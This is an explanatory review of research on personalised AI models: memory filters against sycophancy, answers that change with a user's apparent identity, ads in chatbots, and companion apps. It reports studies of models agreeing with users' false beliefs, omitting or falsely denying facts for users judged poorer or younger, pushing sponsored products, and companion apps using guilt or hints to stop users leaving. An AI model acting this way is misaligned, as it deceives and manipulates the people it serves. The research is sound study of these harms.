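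The filter reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four small models tested. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy across the benchmark was 44.0% with the filter and 13.5% when the system dropped every memory. But selecting memories was not clearly better than labelling all of them. When a memory directly contradicted evidence in the prompt, three of the four models still answered in line with the memory at least 80% of the time.

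Cruder filters have a worse trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories lost far fewer helpful ones but left sycophancy almost unchanged. A user's opinion about a topic is often highly relevant to a question about it, so a filter based on relevance will tend to let the opinion through.

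Filtering can also happen inside the model. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a probe to estimate when personal information is likely to distort a factual answer. If the estimated risk is high, the system subtracts the information's effect on the model's activations. Gentler versions adjust the activations in proportion to the risk. On three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method raised a combined score for factual and personal questions by more than 50% on average.

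Developers could also try to personalise the style of an answer but not its content. The Reddit results suggest that this is possible, since the answers became warmer without shifting the blame. But Kelley and Riedl warn that readers may hear warmth and hedging as agreement. A strict separation would also fail Tom, because the content of the advice he gets should depend on his medicines, though not on his opinion of doctors.

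In the PRISK tests, asking a model to check its own answer removed obvious mentions of the profile but left the deeper effects in place. Removing those may require changes in training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 20% starting rate, a penalty of 1 point would cancel the advantage of agreement and keep the rate at 20%. The researchers worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but did not train a model with it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees through emphasis or omission.

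Some evidence from a deployed model suggests that training can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and found that its sycophancy rate in that area was half that of Opus 4.6, with improvements in other areas too. The comparison was Anthropic's own and covered sycophancy in general, not the part that personalisation adds.

Training or steering a model to agree less with users can go too far. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less willing to agree with true statements. Users' stored beliefs are sometimes right when the model is wrong. When Bensal and colleagues gave the memory systems chats with users who held correct beliefs, the models corrected 38–43% of the science and medical answers they had got wrong.

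## Can two people get different facts from the same question?

An assistant can slant an answer by leaving out a fact it would have told somebody else, even if it doesn't agree with the user about anything. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot built to display the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In a conversation about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct flights as an option. When the researchers adjusted the model's activations to set its internal estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

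The second answer contained a false statement as well as an omission. If the model had only listed connecting flights, every sentence could have been true and the traveller would still have missed the quicker option. That would be selective emphasis, which means shaping a person's view by what an answer includes, omits or puts first. Anyone can check a false claim about flights with one search, but an accurate list of connecting flights gives the reader no reason to search.

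The model was Llama 2 13B, a small one from 2023, and a single example doesn't show how often assistants do this today.

### When is it fair to leave a fact out?

Every answer leaves out most of what the model could have included, and good tailoring depends on these omissions. Priya, the physiotherapist, doesn't need to be told what a tendon is. But it is hard to distinguish her case from the traveller's.

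One test is whether the missing fact is relevant to the person's next decision. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in a cooperative conversation give each other as much information as they need. Later writers in this tradition judge a remark's relevance by how much it improves the listener's next decision. By that measure, direct flights matter to almost anyone planning the trip, while the definition of a tendon makes no difference to Priya.

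On its own, this test requires too much, because almost any fact could change somebody's decision. A workable version also takes into account how much is at stake, so that a drug interaction counts for more than a slightly cheaper knee brace. The person may also already know some of the facts that matter to the decision. Priya surely knows that a locked knee needs a doctor, though the assistant is only guessing that she does.

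It also matters whether the user asked for the filter. Priya did when she told her assistant to skip the basics, but people who tell an assistant about themselves haven't necessarily asked it to filter anything. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examined how ChatGPT's answers varied when its custom instructions or memory contained political statements such as "I prioritize gun rights over gun control". Someone who stores that sentence has given an opinion about gun laws without asking the assistant to leave out evidence for the other side.

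An assistant can apply even a real request more broadly than the user intended. For example, a request to "keep it brief" might also shorten an answer about whether two medicines are safe together. The most useful test is therefore whether users would endorse the omission if they knew about it. Priya probably wouldn't mind that her assistant had left out the definition of a tendon. The person asking about the two medicines would be alarmed, and the traveller would want to know why the assistant had decided what they could afford.

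The endorsement test is harder to apply than the others. An assistant can't ask about each omission without revealing what it left out, so it has to predict the user's reaction. People might also endorse a filter that harms them, such as one that removes all bad news about their health.

A reasonable rule combines the three. An assistant can freely adapt its wording, order and level of detail. It should keep any fact that could change an important decision, unless the fact doesn't apply to this person or the person has asked the assistant to leave it out and understands roughly what they will miss. The rule still permits very different answers. Someone who takes no medicines, for example, doesn't need Tom's warning about ibuprofen and warfarin.

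### Do answers change with the person who seems to be asking?

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied whether markers of identity in the way people write change the answers language models give to the same questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Users may not know they are revealing these markers. Markers of race, gender and age consistently influenced the answers.

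Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who had the same symptoms. When asked factual questions about politics, they were more likely to give older people conservative answers and younger people liberal ones. They also recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. Age can be a good reason to change medical advice, but it doesn't change the correct answer to a factual question about politics.

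In earlier tests reported in Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, researchers gave three models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, short biographies of the user before multiple-choice questions. All three were less accurate when the biography suggested less education. Those models date from 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The size and consistency of these effects depend on how the model learns who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements of identity, and conversation histories, some of which were written by a language model. Names and generated histories moved answers furthest from the baseline overall, but explicit statements accounted for most of the differences between groups. The researchers suspect that models were partly reacting to an unfamiliar kind of prompt. When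 adding a name changes an answer, the reason may therefore be unrelated to the group the name suggests.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 14.8 million prompts asking for advice. Different cues for the same group produced only partly overlapping changes in the responses, and estimates of bias between groups were unstable. In an example from *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered a survey question about confidence in elections on behalf of a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia. It gave contradictory answers depending on whether it read his details in a profile or had to infer them from dialogue.

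The differences may still be real, but a claim such as "this model gives poorer people less information" needs evidence from several kinds of cue, preferably including text that real users wrote.

### Does the model know the missing fact?

A description of the user might worsen a model's answer by disrupting its internal knowledge, or by changing what it writes while that knowledge stays intact. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthful answers, on behalf of users with different identities, and separately examined the model's internal knowledge. The user's identity changed the model's answers, but the model's internal knowledge stayed highly stable.

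This fits the Hawaii case, where the model had offered direct flights before it denied that they existed. It is also encouraging, because developers may be able to fix such answers without teaching the model anything new.

The researchers propose that the system answer in two stages. It first removes details about the user that don't bear on the question and works out the content of the answer. It then presents that content in a way that suits the user. If Tom asked about painkillers, his age and his use of warfarin would affect the content, but his job and politics would not. His wish for everyday words would affect only the presentation.

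The method needs no extra training. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* reports that it cut identity-dependent bias by an average of 66.3% across four benchmarks and 18 identities, compared with ordinary prompting. However, the method depends on correctly deciding which details are essential, which is also difficult for memory filters.

### An audit with invented figures

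A user can't see what an answer has left out, but an auditor can look for omissions by asking the same question on behalf of different people. Suppose she wants to know whether an assistant tells people less about knee surgery if they have less schooling. She first asks doctors to list ten facts that anyone deciding on the operation should know, such as the risks, the recovery time and the option of a second opinion. She does this before seeing any answers, so that they can't influence the list.

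She then writes two profiles that differ in only one line. One user has a university degree, and the other left school at 16. She asks, "Should I have surgery on my torn cartilage?" once with each profile. The assistant gives the graduate eight of the ten facts and the other user five.

That could easily be luck, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the assistant had the same 65% chance of mentioning each fact to either user, independently of the others. If each user asked once, their answers would differ by three or more facts about 24% of the time.

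The auditor therefore asks each question 20 times in fresh chats. Suppose the averages are still 8.0 and 5.0, and the count varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The 95% margin of error for the gap is

> 1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.93

so the true gap is probably between 2.1 and 3.9 facts, and chance is a poor explanation. If the averages had settled at 6.6 and 6.4 instead, the first result would have been a fluke.

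She can check this without the formula by randomly splitting all 40 answers into two piles of 20 and comparing the average number of facts in each. She would repeat this thousands of times. If the averages almost never differ by three or more, the profile probably caused the original difference.

A real gap can still be fair, so the auditor next checks which facts are missing. Recovery time, second opinions and alternatives to surgery matter just as much to someone who left school at 16, so tailoring doesn't justify rarely mentioning them to the second user. If the second profile had also said that the user couldn't have a general anaesthetic, some of the difference might have reflected good advice.

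Two further checks would make the result more convincing. She could compare both answers with an unpersonalised one, which would show whether the graduate was getting extra facts or the other user was losing some. She could also signal schooling in several ways, because a single line in a profile may not have the same effect as a real person's writing style or chat history.

### What a real audit found

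Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) did this kind of audit on advice about giving up smoking in *Same Question, Different Answers*. In April and May 2026, they put four questions to six models on behalf of 12 invented people, repeating each question five times for each person. The people were aged 16, 21, 40 or 68, and described themselves as novice, informed or expert. A program then searched each answer for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit lines.

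Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.17 facts for novices and 2.74 for experts. When a 40-year-old lung specialist who secretly smoked asked it how to quit, one answer included only two of the seven facts and talked about the shame that healthcare workers feel. The two Claude models' answers to experts were no longer than their answers to novices, so more advanced facts don't seem to have replaced the missing ones.

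The lung specialist had said that he knew the clinical literature, but he had not asked the assistant to leave out the treatments. Yousefi and colleagues point out that omissions like this discourage people from giving context, which is supposed to get them better answers.

The largest differences were by age. Every model named prescription medicines to the 16-year-olds much less often than to adults. The researchers then repeated the test with a system prompt that set a "factual floor", a list of core facts that every user should get whenever they are relevant. The model could still adapt its tone, vocabulary and framing. The table shows the percentage of answers that named a prescription medicine, each calculated from 60 answers.

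| Model | Age 16, no floor | Age 40, no floor | Age 16, with floor | Age 40, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 65 | 87 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 88 | 83 | 83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55 | 98 | 75 | 75 |

Some of the original gap may have been appropriate. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved these medicines for adolescents who want to stop smoking. But the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues guidance on preventive care, says only that there is too little evidence to judge treatment at that age. A good answer could name the medicines and explain why a doctor wouldn't normally start with them. The program counted any mention of a drug, whether the answer recommended it or advised against it, so the audit can't show how often the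 models gave that explanation.

For the same reason, equal figures are not the right goal. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a proper floor would depend on age, as theirs already depended on pregnancy. The prompt told models not to recommend these medicines to pregnant users, and in a spot check none did. Five models still named the drugs to warn against them, while Grok mostly stopped mentioning them. This omission probably explains most of Grok's drop among 40-year-olds, since one of the four questions was about quitting while pregnant.

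A floor doesn't have to make answers longer. With the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers shrank from about 1,120 words to 600. On the three questions that didn't concern pregnancy, they still covered more of the seven facts, an average of 5.8 instead of 4.4. But Grok 4.3's answers shrank too much, to less than half their former length, and the share that mentioned health risks dropped from 83% to 63%. A company would have to test the prompt on each model it used.

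The invented people differed in more than age and expertise. For example, the 40-year-old expert was a doctor and the 68-year-old expert was a pharmacist, and their smoking histories varied. The study therefore shows that different people got different facts, but not exactly which detail caused the difference.

### How advertising uses chats and memory

The omissions described so far could have happened without anyone intending them. Advertising gives companies a reason to want such omissions, because an advertiser gains if the user never hears about a cheaper or better alternative.

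OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads may appear below answers for adults on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page the company keeps updating. The system chooses them based partly on the current conversation. If a user has switched on ad personalisation and memory, it can also use past chats and saved memories. Switching ad personalisation off stops this, but the ads can still reflect the current chat.

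Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the ad system uses a language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation. This is valuable to advertisers because, as OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* notes, people often use the chatbot while comparing options or working towards a decision.

OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ad system is separate from the chat model, which by default can't see the ads, and advertisers don't receive users' chats or memories. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Tom's chats may determine which running shoes he sees advertised, but not what the assistant tells him about running shoes.

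Users have to take the company's word for that, although an audit could test it. Researchers could repeatedly ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and compare which products and drawbacks the answers mention.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with Meta AI in most regions to choose the posts, videos and ads they see on its other services (Meta, 2025). Someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation or politics to show people ads, but its announcement doesn't extend that promise to posts and videos.

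The information can also come from other people. Facebook's revised policy covers what others tell Meta AI about a user, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* by Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. If a friend asks the assistant for marathon tips on Tom's behalf, it could receive data about Tom even if he never uses it.

Google has moved more slowly. Android Authority's *Google Gemini could soon get ads* (2026) reports that a Google executive said on the first-quarter 2026 earnings call that the company was open to ads in the Gemini app but in no hurry. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says the company never uses personal data in Google Photos for ads unless the user makes it available to services that support ads, for example by connecting Photos to the Personal Intelligence feature in Google Search.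 A setting that seems meant to improve answers can therefore also affect advertising.

### When the sponsor gets into the answer

Several experiments have tested what happens when the assistant itself promotes a product, without the separation that OpenAI describes. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to work ads into their answers lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%. A company could therefore add ads without making the assistant noticeably less capable. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a summary of research on such ads, reports that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions.

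*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who read e-books each picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

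| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

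The average in the last column counts people who noticed no bias as zero. Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot wrote. The labels had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learn from a label that a book is sponsored, but not that the chatbot is arguing for it.

Much of that argument was selective emphasis. The persuading chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, which it summarised flatly and often with caveats. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives in these ways. They also chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot linked a sponsored book to what they had said about themselves. These are only associations, because the models chose their own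 tactics in each conversation and may have adapted them to readers who were already easier to persuade.

Participants could also give up their book for $1. About a third kept it, and this share did not differ significantly between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so most people who had kept their book still wanted it. This shows a weakness in the endorsement test, because people can be content with their choice without knowing what they would have chosen if the chatbot had described every book with the same care.

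Users have more to lose when the sponsored product costs more. Wu and colleagues gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant, with a system prompt that suggested favouring certain airlines but didn't require it. The models had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

The models also recommended the more expensive flight more often to users who seemed wealthier. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested high socioeconomic status and 48.6% of those whose requests suggested low status. Here, guesses about wealth worked against the rich, whereas in the Hawaii example a user whom the model took to be poor lost an option. Neither group had asked the assistant to consider their income. Claude Opus 4.5, however, treated the two groups almost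 alike.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. The table probably helps because the model must fill in a price for each flight. But the test involved only two flights, and both were in the prompt. An assistant choosing from a catalogue of thousands of products could still leave the cheapest one out of the table.

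The defence also relies on the user knowing that there is something to compare. In another test, Maier and colleagues told the assistant to promote its sponsors, all payday lenders, and had users describe money troubles. The open models promoted a payday loan in 95.8% of answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so every time. Users with money troubles need to hear about options other than borrowing, which a table of lenders wouldn't include.

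## What changes when the chatbot acts as a companion?

The shopping assistants in those experiments dealt with each person once. A companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, may talk with the same person every day for months. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI build apps for this purpose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

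Users can form close bonds with companion chatbots. About half of the Replika users in one study had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some users reacted with something like grief.

### How a companion could steer someone

Suppose Maya has moved to a new city and talks most evenings to a companion called Leo. Over the past few months she has told Leo that a work party in March left her drained, that she is sleeping badly, and that she loved having dinner with two of the same colleagues. When she asks whether she should go to a colleague's birthday party on Saturday, Leo replies that parties tire her out and she needs the rest. Both points are true, but leaving out the dinner is selective emphasis.

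Leo's answer is effective because it draws on worries Maya has already disclosed, while a stranger could only offer general reasons for staying at home. People seem willing to share this kind of information. In the trial that Kirk and colleagues ran after their survey, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 on a 100-point scale, well above their scores for feeling understood by the chatbot or relying on it.

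A companion chatbot's persona affects how a user takes its advice. Because it always has the same name and the same gentle manner, she is likely to treat its answer as a friend's opinion instead of checking it. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her. A warm manner can also make the answers worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to add empathy and closeness while preserving every fact. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic.

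The remembered history makes the omission hard to spot. The traveller who heard only about connecting flights could have searched for direct ones, but Maya can't search for how she felt at dinner last month, and she may not remember telling Leo about it. The answer is also made up of things she said, so she has little reason to doubt it.

The way companion apps make money could bias their answers. They earn it from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, which all tend to grow with use. If a company trains its model on how long people keep chatting, or keeps whichever version holds them longest, the model will favour answers that leave Maya at home talking to Leo, even if nobody instructs it to discourage parties. She would have trouble noticing this, because each answer on its own would seem kind.

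Little is publicly known about how often companies make such choices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from user engagement, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children*. The commission had yet to publish its report in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Meanwhile, researchers have tested parts of the chain separately.

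### What people get from companions

Users often find companions accepting, non-judgemental and emotionally available, according to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026). *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which users said it helped to rehearse difficult conversations with companions and was comforting to have their feelings taken seriously. But the study also found more signs of distress in their social media posts after they began using companions.

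Experiments have also found benefits. In those described in the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without the app.

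A chatbot companion looks less helpful when compared with regular contact with a person. The same review reports a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned fellow student reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly first, which may have given them an advantage. For someone with nobody to text, the comparison with YouTube may be more relevant.

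### Five days of relationship advice

If people grow close to a chatbot because it has information about them, they should feel closer to a personalised one. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in September 2026. For five days, 992 adults spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their relationships with a chatbot. The survey group's chatbot had a persona based on the intake questionnaire, the memory group's had summaries of the earlier sessions, and the control group's had neither.

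Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Average closeness was 4.22 in the survey group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.16 in the control group. It rose by about 0.15 points a day in the control group and at a similar rate in the others, so closeness seems to have depended on time spent with the chatbot rather than on the information it had stored about them.

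Memory may lead people to reveal more to a chatbot without realising it. The researchers counted the pieces of personal information in each participant's messages, and the count rose in every group but faster in the memory group. Yet participants' ratings of how intimate their conversations had been did not differ between groups.

However, the disclosure counts were an exploratory result. The researchers corrected their preregistered main outcomes for the number of tests, but not the exploratory ones, and with so many outcomes some will look significant by chance. The average count was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed significance after a separate correction.

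Comfort with asking other people for advice, a registered outcome, fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. At the end, the survey group was significantly more comfortable than the control group with asking experts, while the difference for friends was just short of significance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this explanation. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the fall could partly come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

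Another exploratory result is easy to misinterpret. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, so this is not good evidence that people dislike advice from a system that has information about them. Both groups' chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalise, and those instructions may have changed how the chatbots wrote.

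The trial also tested only a mild form of companionship. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers told it not to. A commercial companion might have no such instruction.

A longer trial found that sycophancy had some of the effect that personalisation lacked. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used a neutral chatbot, a small effect. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for more than half of this effect.

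### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk and colleagues used activation steering to make Llama 3.1 70B more or less relationship-seeking, a style that included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They created five versions, with strengths from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (very warm).

The 2,028 adults in the main trial each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to use a model with or without access to their earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

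The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment. Compared with the cold versions, they raised the feeling of being understood by 10.3 points out of 100, sadness when conversations ended by 6.0, reliance by 2.7 and comfort with disclosure by 2.5. Participants' desire to seek AI companionship in future also rose by 5.8 points. Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 had an estimated natural strength of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already more than halfway to the peak.

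People enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less over time but remained attached to them. In the first session, participants rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same month, participants became sadder at the end of conversations, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

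In 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot increased while liking for it declined, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. These cases were identified from questionnaire answers, not clinical diagnoses, and some of these people may only have been sorry that a paid daily routine was ending.

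The relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot lifted mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect shrank over time, and after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The researchers think the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than directly caused harm, because the politics group seemed to end up better off than people who had only one conversation.

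Memory again had little effect. Participants could easily tell whether the model remembered them, but memory didn't change their wellbeing or how engaging they found the model. It shifted their ratings of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3.0 points, compared with 14.5 points for the relationship-seeking manner. Even participants whose model had no memory rated the relationship-seeking versions as 13.2 points more personalised. A warm manner can therefore make people feel known without any data about them. If Maya deleted everything Leo had stored, she might feel just as well understood the next evening.

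### What happens when a user says goodbye

The revenue motive should be easiest to see when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye before they go. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye in 11.5–23.2% of conversations and in more than half of the longest ones.

They then tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did.

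The audit can't show that the companies intended this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a possessive character may have acted that way because its role called for it. The contrast with Flourish suggests that an app can avoid the behaviour, but one app is weak evidence about why the others don't.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

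| The companion's reply | Seconds spent after it | Messages sent after it | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
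| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The researchers report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure must refer to messages, and it is large mainly because people sent almost none after the chatbot gave a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as they might with a person.

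The most effective reply, a hint that there was more to say, was also the one people minded least. It made them curious without making them more likely to want to quit, whereas the needy and coercive replies annoyed them. A company that tested its replies on both time spent and cancellations would therefore tend to keep the hint and drop the rest.

These experiments are weaker evidence about long relationships, because participants had only just met the companion. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the companion. Messages that rely on guilt might work better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year, but this study did not test that.

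### Does knowing someone make a chatbot more persuasive?

Many people fear that a chatbot with personal information about its users could find the argument that would persuade each of them. The results of three well-known studies seem to conflict, largely because the studies used different comparisons.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that tailoring messages made them more persuasive in seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first two, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts for opposite personalities, such as outgoing and reserved people, and participants said which advert in each pair was more persuasive. They generally preferred the one that matched their own personality, except on agreeableness, and telling them how the adverts had been made did not remove the effect.

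These two studies compared a matching message with one written for the opposite kind of person. An outgoing reader might prefer the matching advert partly because the other one suited them badly, and a good general advert might have done as well as either. Readers also judged how persuasive an advert was, which is easier to change than what they believe or buy.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of opinion in live debates. Each of the 900 participants debated a social or political question for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who did not have it. Without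 it, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

The study no longer provides firm evidence of a gain from personalisation. The original paper concluded that the personal facts made the difference, but it had miscalculated the direct comparison needed to show this, between GPT-4 with and without the facts. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that the facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

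In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much personalisation adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They put people's opinions and reasons in the prompt, trained models on personal data, and used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. Overall, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and none of the methods added more than 1 point. A basic instruction to persuade moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling the model to use facts and evidence added another 2.3. These fact-heavy arguments also tended to be less accurate.

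The effect of personalisation may be small here because even the unpersonalised model could respond to whatever people typed. The adverts in Matz and colleagues' studies could not adapt in this way. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best guide to what a short profile adds to a political conversation, because it is much larger and compares each model with an unpersonalised version.

Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had GPT-5.4 argue against expert advice about an invented flood-defence project. Among 407 participants, the assistant with no personal touches was the most persuasive. Referring to people's jobs or hobbies made it less persuasive, as did greetings, praise and emojis, but using both together was about as persuasive as using neither. The assistant announced that it was explaining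 things in terms of the person's background, which may have put people off. A companion that chose the right memory to mention without announcing it would be subtler.

Feeling close to a chatbot doesn't always make people easier to persuade. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change what they donated.

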